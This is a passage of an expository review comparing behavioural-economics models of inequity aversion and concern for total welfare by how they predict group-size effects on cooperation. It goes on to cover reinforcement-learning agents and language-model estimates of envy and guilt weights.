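In their one-shot experiments, Barcelo and Capraro found that larger groups cooperated more in the public goods game and less in the prisoner's dilemma. The Fehr-Schmidt model predicts only the second result, so they asked whether other models predict both. Later one-shot experiments did not reproduce the public goods result, so a model that predicts it isn't necessarily right, but the comparison still shows where the theories differ.

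As in the Fehr-Schmidt thresholds, k is the net cost of cooperating and h is the gain to each other player. The total benefit to the others, (N − 1)h, grows with each added player in the public goods game with γ fixed, but stays at b in the dilemma with b and c fixed, where each person's share shrinks. Group size therefore affects someone who cares about the total differently from someone who cares about individual payoffs.

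### Total welfare and the worst-off player

Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, proposed in 2002 that people want to raise everyone's payoff, especially the lowest. Leaving reciprocity aside, player i's utility is

Vᵢ = (1 − λ)xᵢ + λ[δ · min(x₁, …, x_N) + (1 − δ)(x₁ + … + x_N)]

where λ is the weight on social welfare and δ is the part of that weight that goes to the worst-off player. Both lie between 0 and 1.

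When δ = 0, a player's utility is her own money plus λ times everyone else's. Cooperating costs her k and gives the others (N − 1)h in total, so she cooperates when λ is at least k/[(N − 1)h]. In the public goods game this threshold is (1 − γ)/[γ(N − 1)], which falls as the group grows. In the dilemma it is c/b for any group size. Barcelo and Capraro show that this version predicts the public goods result but not the decline in the dilemma.

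Now let δ be above zero. If everyone else cooperates and she defects, the others are the worst-off players. By cooperating she raises each of their payoffs, and so the minimum, by h. Her gain from cooperating in the dilemma is

−(1 − λ)c + λ(1 − δ)(b − c) + λδ · b/(N − 1)

Group size appears only in the last term, which shrinks as N grows, so cooperation falls. In the public goods game, the last term, λδγ, doesn't depend on N, but the middle term, λ(1 − δ)(γN − 1), grows with N, so cooperation rises. The two-parameter version therefore predicts both effects of group size. The table shows the smallest λ at which a player cooperates if everyone else does.

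| Game | Players | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game, γ = 0.5 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Public goods game, γ = 0.5 | 40 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, b = 30, c = 10 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, b = 30, c = 10 | 11 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

The last column is identical to the Fehr-Schmidt thresholds for β. When everyone else cooperates, a player who cares only about herself and the worst-off player makes the same choices as one who feels guilty about being ahead. This may be why Barcelo and Capraro describe the extra term as inequity aversion, but it represents a different motive. Unlike an envious Fehr-Schmidt player, a player with Charness and Rabin's utility never gives up part of her own payoff to make a richer player poorer, because that would lower the total payoff without helping the worst-off player.

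Free riders also affect the two motives differently. A Charness-Rabin player who cooperates raises the minimum by h if at least one other player cooperates, since the cooperators are then the worst off. If nobody else cooperates, she makes herself the worst-off player. In a pair, the other cooperator has to be her partner, but in a group of eleven it can be any of ten people. The predicted decline in the dilemma therefore requires some optimism about whether others will cooperate. With b = 30 and c = 10, it disappears if a player thinks each of the others has less than about a 32 percent chance of cooperating.

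Charness and Rabin based their model on 29 small games with 467 participants. About half of the participants made sacrifices that increased inequality when doing so cost them little and raised the total payoff, and few paid to reduce inequality by lowering someone else's payoff. Charness and Rabin argue that earlier experiments confounded inequality reduction with other motives, because reducing inequality was often the only way to depart from self-interest. They acknowledge that their simple model can't explain why people reject low ultimatum offers, so they add reciprocity, which brings three more parameters. In their games, people sacrificed to help the other player 44 percent of the time when that player had had no move, but only 11 percent of the time after that player had treated them badly.

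### Shares of the total

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in *ERC*, assume that people care about their own payoff and their relative standing. A player's utility is v(xᵢ, σᵢ), where xᵢ is her payoff and σᵢ is her share of the group's total payoff. For a given payoff, her utility is highest with an equal share, 1/N. The theory otherwise places few restrictions on the shape of v.

In Barcelo and Capraro's dilemma, each player started with 10 cents. If everyone else cooperated, a player ended with 30 cents by cooperating and 40 by defecting, in both group sizes. Defecting raised her share of the total from 50 to 100 percent in a pair, but only from 9.1 to 12.9 percent in a group of eleven. If people dislike exceeding the equal share by a given proportion just as much in both group sizes, they should cooperate less in the larger group.

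The prediction is less clear for the public goods game. At γ = 0.5, a lone free rider's share is 43 percent above the equal share in a group of four and 5 percent above it in a group of forty, which suggests less cooperation in the large group. But the free rider also earns about eight times as much in the large group, and the theory allows concern about shares to grow with income. Predicted cooperation can therefore rise, fall or stay the same as the group grows, depending on v. In *Translucent Players*, Valerio Capraro and Joseph Halpern report that a function can be found for each of the four games they consider, but that they could not find one that worked for all four.

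They also describe a choice that counts against this kind of model. More than 90 percent of people would rather give a dollar to a stranger than burn it. A person who wants only equal shares should burn it, since she gets nothing either way. A Fehr-Schmidt player with any envy should burn it too, if she sees herself and the stranger as starting with equal amounts.

### Forecasting how a team would do

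Capraro's "cooperative equilibrium" has no free parameters. Players forecast what would happen if everyone acted as a single team that maximized the total payoff. They know that others may leave the team, and the theory sets the probability that any given player leaves at

I / (I + D)

where I is what he would gain by leaving alone and D is what he would lose if others left too. The forecast combines the payoff if nobody leaves with the worst payoff a loyal member could get if somebody does. If the forecast beats the payoff from selfish play, players cooperate just enough to earn the forecast amount when everyone does the same.

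In the public goods game with four players, 10 cents each and γ = 0.5, a player who leaves full cooperation gains 5 cents and risks losing 10, so the probability of leaving is one third. The chance that none of the other three leaves is 29.6 percent. The forecast payoff is 0.296 × 20 + 0.704 × 5, or about 9.4 cents. This is less than the 10 cents from keeping the money, so the predicted contribution is zero. In a group of forty, leaving also gains 5 cents but risks 190. Each player is therefore much less likely to leave, and the forecast rises to about 76 cents, which everyone can earn if each contributes 3.46 cents.

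In the dilemma, each player leaves with probability c/b, or one third, whatever the group size. The chance that nobody else leaves falls from 67 percent in a pair to under 2 percent in a group of eleven, and predicted cooperation falls from 50 percent to zero.

The theory gets both directions right, but its predicted levels are mostly far off. Barcelo and Capraro observed contributions of 3.92 and 6.91 cents where it predicts 0 and 3.46. In the dilemma, they observed 41 and 26 percent cooperation where it predicts 50 and 0. Larger groups would not close the gap, because at γ = 0.5 the predicted contribution never exceeds 3.7 cents at any group size, and predicted cooperation in the dilemma is already zero with four players. Barcelo and Capraro suggest adding random error, but the theory would then lose its main attraction, which is that it has nothing to adjust. The theory also applies only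 to very symmetric games. According to *Translucent Players*, it fails to predict that firms competing on price cooperate less when the minimum permitted price is higher.

### Players who think others can see through them

*Translucent Players* keeps players selfish but changes what they believe. A player who intends to cooperate worries that if she switches to defecting, others may notice and defect as well. She believes that any one player has a probability t of noticing the switch and a probability p of cooperating otherwise. The paper calls these probabilities α and β, but they are unrelated to the Fehr-Schmidt parameters for envy and guilt.

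By defecting in the public goods game, she saves 1 − γ and expects to lose the contributions of tp(N − 1) others, each worth γ to her. She therefore cooperates when

tpγ(N − 1) > 1 − γ

Cooperation rises with group size because more people might notice a defection. At γ = 0.5 and p = 0.6, a player in a group of four cooperates only if t is above 56 percent, while in a group of forty the threshold is 4.3 percent.

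The paper analyzes the prisoner's dilemma only for pairs, but its reasoning extends to larger groups. Each defection a player provokes by switching lowers her payoff by b/(N − 1). She expects to provoke tp(N − 1) of them, so group size cancels out and she cooperates when tpb > c. A player who cares about total welfare cooperates under the same condition, with λ in place of tp. Translucency therefore explains the decline in cooperation in the dilemma only if people in larger groups expect less cooperation or think others are less likely to notice a switch.

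Although nobody can notice another player's intentions in an anonymous experiment, Capraro and Halpern reply that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, and cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others detect their lies. They also note that in an experiment by Shafir and Tversky, 90 percent of people defected when they knew the other player's choice and 63 percent when they did not. Translucency predicts that difference, because a player who has already chosen can't react. But it also predicts that nobody cooperates once they know the other player's choice, whereas 38 percent of second movers in Blanco and colleagues' experiment cooperated after the first mover had cooperated. Most participants in Gächter and Marino Fages's experiments also gave more when told to suppose that others gave more.

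The table compares the models. The conditions in the second column assume that everyone else cooperates, except the translucency condition, where p already accounts for doubt about whether the others cooperate.

| Model | Condition for cooperating | Larger public goods game, γ fixed | Larger dilemma, b and c fixed | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr-Schmidt | β ≥ k/(k + h) | no change | less | two per person |
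| Charness and Rabin, total welfare only | λ ≥ k/[(N − 1)h] | more | no change | one per person |
| Charness and Rabin, with the worst-off player | λ ≥ k/[δ(k + h) + (1 − δ)(N − 1)h] | more | less | two per person |
| Ockenfels and Bolton | depends on v | undetermined | less, if v treats proportional gaps alike | a whole function |
| Cooperative equilibrium | forecast beats selfish play | more | less | none |
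| *Translucent Players* | tp > k/[(N − 1)h] | more | no change | two beliefs per person |

### Repairing the Fehr-Schmidt model

The simplest addition is random error. Economists usually assume that people can choose any option but are less likely to make a mistake the more it costs them. For selfish players, cooperating costs 1 − γ in one game and c in the other, regardless of group size, so error alone predicts no group-size effect. It also predicts cooperation below 50 percent, because defecting is always better, but *Translucent Players* points out that cooperation in a two-player dilemma reached almost 80 percent when b was ten times c.

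Adding error to the Fehr-Schmidt model would explain why some people cooperate in large groups where their thresholds rule it out, but it would not explain an increase in cooperation with group size in the public goods game. For a given expected share of cooperators, a player gains or loses the same utility by contributing whatever the group size, so the chance of a mistake is also the same.

In the dilemma, allowing for error could even reverse the model's correct prediction that cooperation is lower in larger groups. Suppose a player with α = 1 and β = 0.6 correctly expects 41 percent cooperation in a pair and 26 percent in a group of eleven. Cooperating lowers her utility by the equivalent of 24 cents in the pair but 18 cents in the larger group, because each free rider gets less far ahead of her there. Mistaken cooperation should therefore be more common in the larger group.

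Concern for efficiency works better. Suppose a Fehr-Schmidt player also values other people's money at a fraction a of her own. If everyone else cooperates, her gain from cooperating is

−k + a(N − 1)h + β(k + h)

In the public goods game, the second term grows with N and the third stays at β, so cooperation rises with group size. In the dilemma, the second term stays at ab and the third shrinks, so cooperation falls. The repaired model gives both results because, with a = λ(1 − δ) and β = λδ, its condition is exactly Charness and Rabin's. The two models differ only when there are free riders to envy.

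In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) ran an experiment that separates these terms. They varied what a contributed token returned to the contributor separately from what it paid each of the other players. Each of 32 students made ten one-shot decisions, without feedback, about how many of 25 tokens to contribute in groups of two or four. A token was worth 5 cents if kept.

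In three comparisons between a pair and a group of four, the contributor's cost and the total benefit to the others were the same, but three people shared the benefit in the larger group. This is the N-person dilemma with b and c fixed. Average contributions were lower in the larger group each time, falling from 7.7 tokens to 4.9, from 11.7 to 10.7 and from 14.5 to 10.6. In four other comparisons, the benefit to each other person was fixed, so the total tripled. Contributions rose in three of these, for example from 6.7 to 10.7 tokens. They fell slightly in the fourth, which had γ = 0.8 and was the only one that matched an ordinary public goods game. The same people thus showed both of Barcelo and Capraro's patterns, although over a very small range of group sizes.

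Goeree and colleagues explain the results with altruism and error, and assume that everyone has the same amount of each. In their linear version, a person gives up at most 10 cents to give others a dollar, and spreading a fixed total over more people makes no difference. A non-linear version, in which a given sum matters less the more money the others have in total, captures the decline. When they fitted the Fehr-Schmidt function instead, they estimated guilt at 0.05 and envy (α) at −0.22, which means that people liked those ahead of them to earn more. This counts against inequity aversion, though a single α for everyone could hide an envious minority. They suspect that inequity aversion matters more in bargaining, where people think about how to divide money. Cox and Sadiraj (2007), in *On Modeling Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, likewise conclude that a model of concern for others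 without inequity aversion better explains four recurring patterns in public goods experiments.

### Fit and flexibility

Counting parameters is a crude way to measure flexibility. The Fehr-Schmidt and Charness-Rabin models each have two parameters per person, so a researcher can choose a whole distribution of values. But if everyone else cooperates, no λ and δ strictly between 0 and 1 could make Charness and Rabin's model predict the opposite directions, so its success with the two patterns is not just a matter of fitting.

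Two patterns are very little to explain, and a much simpler rule fits them well. *An Explanation of (First Round) Contributions in Public-Good Experiments* (2014) proposes that first-round contributions depend on how far γ exceeds 1/N, the return needed for a social dilemma. In Barcelo and Capraro's public goods game, that difference was 0.25 in groups of four and 0.475 in groups of forty, and cooperation was 39 and 69 percent. Rewriting their dilemma as a public goods game gives differences of 0.25 for pairs and 0.14 for groups of eleven, where cooperation was 41 and 26 percent. Across these four cases, cooperation rises almost exactly linearly with the difference. But in Wu and colleagues' experiment at γ = 0.4, contributions hardly changed even though the difference rose from 0.15 with four players to 0.375 with forty.

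Concern for total welfare has the same problem. The altruism parameter in Goeree and colleagues' linear model equals λ when δ = 0, and 23 of their 32 participants had estimates between 0.05 and 0.45. At γ = 0.4, the threshold is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.04 in a group of forty. Without error, none of the 32 would contribute in the small group and 72 percent would in the large one. Wu and colleagues observed average contributions of 68 and 66 percent, respectively. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from a model with error, but the predicted increase is very large. Goeree and colleagues also found that linear altruism overstated the effect of group size in groups of up to twelve, though less severely. If people do care about the total, their concern must level off as the number of beneficiaries grows.

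With a fixed multiplier, the total welfare model predicts the effect of group size better than inequity aversion does. At a multiplier of 1.2, the threshold for λ rises only from 0.75 in groups of three to 0.83 in groups of thirty, while the Fehr-Schmidt threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.96. Gächter and Marino Fages found almost no change in contributions. But a λ of 0.75 is far above any of Goeree and colleagues' estimates, so the total welfare model does not explain why people contributed so much in groups of either size.

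More recently, Gavassa Pérez tested several motives in the same people. Besides the two-player dilemma with γ = 0.6, his participants played a "common interest" game in which each contributed token returned 1.2 tokens to both players, so contributing increased a player's own earnings. Many people contributed in this game whatever the other player did, and most of them were conditional cooperators in the dilemma. Concern for the worst-off player can explain this combination, but the Fehr-Schmidt model can't. In that model, a conditional cooperator in the dilemma needs a β of at least 0.4, and her α must be at least as high. She would then refuse to give more than the other player in the common interest game, since each extra token earns her 0.2 but puts her one token further behind.

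Inequality aversion was among the best predictors of choices in both games, along with concern for the worst-off player and a wish to avoid doing what one considers blameworthy. Concern for total payoffs helped to predict choices only in the common interest game. But each player could benefit only one other person, so this motive had much less scope than it would in a group of forty.

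## Simulations with inequity-averse learning agents

Fehr and Schmidt derive which outcomes are equilibria, but not how players would reach them. Simulations address this by giving their utility function to artificial agents that start with no knowledge of a game and must learn to play it. These studies use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favors the actions that led to more reward. Selfish agents trained this way usually fail to cooperate in social dilemmas. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) began this line of work by adding penalties for envy and guilt to the agents' rewards.

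### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

In a one-shot game, each player has a single payoff to compare. In the games that Hughes and colleagues used, agents collect apples worth 1 point each over many steps. If they compared only their rewards from the current step, an agent that had collected fifty apples would appear equal to one that had collected none whenever neither was collecting. An agent that had collected nothing for a hundred steps would appear to be ahead as soon as it got an apple.

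The agents therefore compare running totals in which old rewards fade. Agent j's total at step t is

eⱼ(t) = q · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

where r is the reward at that step and q, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old rewards fade. Agent i then learns from

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − [α / (N − 1)] · Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − [β / (N − 1)] · Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

This is the original utility function with running totals in the two penalties. The 2018 paper misprints a subscript in the guilt term. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the term correctly.

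Smoothing changes what α and β mean, because a lead of one apple now lowers the agent's reward at every step until the lead fades. If q is 0.95, for example, the apple counts 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 times. With β = 0.05, an agent that stays ahead of everyone loses 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, the full value of the apple. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In this example, that β has the same effect as a one-shot β of 1, although it is far below the human average of about 0.33. The weights of learning agents and of people are therefore not comparable.

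### Cleaning a river and sparing an orchard

Both games have five agents, each seeing only a small part of the map. In Cleanup, apples grow only if the agents keep a river clean. Waste builds up constantly, and at the start there is too much of it for any apples to grow. Agents earn nothing for cleaning and must leave the apples to do it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more are left nearby. The chance that one reappears in a given step is 5 percent with at least three others close by, 0.5 percent with one and zero with none, so apples never grow back in a patch that agents have stripped. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

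Guilt helped most in Cleanup. Groups in which all five agents had the guilt penalty collected far more than selfish groups, and two of the five consistently did a lot of cleaning. An agent reduces its lead fastest by cleaning, because that produces apples for the others. Envy did not help, because a fine makes free riding less profitable but doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. Whether eating an apple does harm depends on how many other apples are nearby, which changes all the time, so guilt is a noisy signal. Envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it, because that agent fined the ones that overharvested.

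This fits the theory of costly punishment. An agent gives up 1 point to fine another agent 50. At that ratio, Fehr and Schmidt's condition implies that a lone enforcer with α = 5 would be willing to punish in groups of up to 42, though the comparison is rough because each fine takes 50 points at once. In their equilibrium, the threat of punishment is enough and nobody is fined. Learning agents, however, discover the threat by being fined, and each fine destroys the reward from 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient.

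They also tried delaying the penalties, and the benefits disappeared. Inequity aversion therefore seems to work partly by giving agents an immediate signal of harm that would otherwise show up much later. This mechanism has no counterpart in the Fehr-Schmidt model, whose players already understand the consequences of their choices.

A theoretical argument in the paper's supplement considers the short run, when a defector earns more than a cooperator but has not yet harmed anyone. If a share p of a large group cooperates, guilt outweighs the defector's advantage only if βp is above 1. No β that Fehr and Schmidt allow is high enough, whatever the group size. A smoothed penalty can overcome this limit because it counts the same advantage many times.

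Simulations like these can show that a preference is sufficient for cooperation in a particular environment and with a particular way of learning, but not that people have that preference, because other preferences also produce cooperation. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) gave agents a mixture of altruism and fairness based on expected future rewards. In versions of the same two games, these agents earned more in total than inequity-averse agents, and their earnings were more equal.

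### Changing the number of agents

Hughes and colleagues kept the group at five, so their results don't show the effect of group size. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) varied group size with Fehr-Schmidt rewards in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. They compared Hughes and colleagues' agent with a new one that cannot see the others' rewards. The new agent learns to predict its own rewards and applies those predictions to what it sees the others do. In one version, it also forecasts what the others are about to earn.

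The table gives the average number of apples a whole group collected per episode in their version of the river game, over eight training runs. The last column shows agents that gain when the others' average reward rises.

| Agents | Selfish | Hughes and colleagues' agent | New agent with forecasts | Benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 | 820 | 664 | 1,010 |
| 5 | 248 | 964 | 1,353 | 1,530 |
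| 7 | 313 | 345 | 1,006 | 2,609 |

For Hughes and colleagues' agent, the yield per agent fell from 273 apples in groups of three to 193 in groups of five and 49 in groups of seven, which was hardly more than selfish agents collected. This looks like a strong negative group-size effect. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an inequity-averse agent can fall behind more others in a larger group, though they did not test this. This can't explain the drop from three to seven agents, because they tuned α and β separately for each group size and ended up with no envy (α = 0) and β = 0.03 for both sizes. The formula also averages over the others, so more comparisons do not by themselves mean a larger penalty.

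Tuning is a more likely cause of the drop to 345 apples. In groups of seven, the new agent without forecasts collected 1,069 apples, although it differs from Hughes and colleagues' agent mainly in estimating the others' rewards instead of observing them. In groups of five, such estimates correlated almost perfectly with the true rewards. But the tuning procedure, which used only three training runs per setting, gave the new agent a β of 0.1 instead of 0.03. The drop may therefore be due more to a poor choice of β than to the size of the group.

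The benevolent agents collected the most apples at every group size, but their poorest member always ended up with nothing. With five agents, the poorest member got 96 apples in Hughes and colleagues' version and 252 in the new version with forecasts. Forecasts help because an agent that has just eaten appears much better off than one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. Without forecasts, a strong guilt penalty can make agents stop eating.

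A second game, Escape Room, is simple enough to compare with the original theory. At each of up to five steps, an agent can pull a lever, stand at a door or do nothing. An agent loses 1 point for pulling. If at least half of the agents pull at once, the door opens and every agent standing at it gains 10. Hughes and colleagues' agent reached the maximum total of 17 points in groups of five, but only 3.8 of a possible 45 in groups of ten.

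In a single step, no player in the Fehr-Schmidt model would pull the lever. Suppose the door needs one more puller. A player who pulls gives up 1 point and removes her 1-point lead over those already pulling, who are two of the four others in a group of five and four of the nine others in a group of ten. This relieves guilt worth 0.5β or 0.44β, less than the point she gives up. The agents probably learned to pull because an agent that holds out is penalized at every step for a growing lead. Since the relief is almost the same in both groups, the theory does not explain why the agents failed in groups of ten. The new agent, with the same kind of preference, reached the maximum in groups of three to twelve.

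In the harvesting game, Hughes and colleagues' agents, playing in groups of seven, ended with an average total of −1,935 points, compared with 211 for selfish agents. Only fines can produce such losses. The average is very imprecise (its 95 percent interval is plus or minus 4,576), so a few disastrous runs may have caused most of the loss. With nine agents, nearly every type with a social preference lost heavily, including the benevolent one, so inequity aversion is not the only cause.

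As with people, the effect of group size depends on what stays fixed as the group grows. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) varied the number of ordinary learners, without Fehr-Schmidt rewards. In its river game, the apple growth rate rises in proportion to the number of agents, and total reward rose steadily with group size. In its harvesting game, where apples are limited, groups of two to four did well, but larger groups overharvested because each agent bore a smaller share of the future loss.

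### Unequal agents and borrowed weights

Demir and colleagues tested inequity aversion among agents with unequal rewards. Their harvesting game always had ten agents, five of which received 0.5 points per apple and five 1.5. The low-reward agents fell behind even when all agents behaved alike. With inequity aversion, they stopped moving and left the remaining apples to the others. Cooperation improved when the researchers measured each agent's reward relative to its own possible range, adjusted the weights for individual agents and let agents share information locally.

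Researchers usually choose an agent's weights by trying several values and keeping the ones that work, so those values are poor evidence about people. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, instead estimated a guilt weight from 40 people's happiness ratings after a partner had lost out. Two agents trained with this weight, 1.118, chose a safe option over a lottery 45.9 percent of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4 percent. With a weight of 1, the rate was 39.8 percent. But the human estimate has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt, and each condition had only one training run. The penalty also depends on how far the partner's payoff falls below the lottery's average, whereas β weights how far it falls below the agent's own payoff.

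### Envy and guilt in language models

Other researchers infer α and β from the choices of language models. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports α = 0.454 and β = 0.542 for Google's model Gemma in an ultimatum game, and describes these values as a reversal of the human pattern. But this α is close to Nunnari and Pozzi's human average, and β was at least as large as α in most of their cases too. The estimate also conflicts with Gemma's behavior, because Gemma accepted any positive offer, whereas a Fehr-Schmidt responder with α = 0.454 rejects offers below 24 percent of the sum.

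Two other papers use broader models of choice. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adds a weight for Kantian morality, the tendency to choose what would be best if the other player did the same. Without this weight, a language model that cooperates for this reason could appear to have a high β. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates preferences from mistakes, but it puts a single weight on the absolute payoff gap, so it cannot distinguish envy from guilt. None of these papers estimates α and β in groups of different sizes.

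Even good estimates from single decisions might not predict how language models behave in a repeated public goods game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that eight of eleven models contributed within a preset margin of human levels in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven models contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same and one contributed less. A simple program that imitates human conditional cooperators reproduced the usual decline, from 48 to 7 percent of the endowment. Groups of language models are therefore a poor substitute for human groups in testing how cooperation changes with group size, especially over many rounds.
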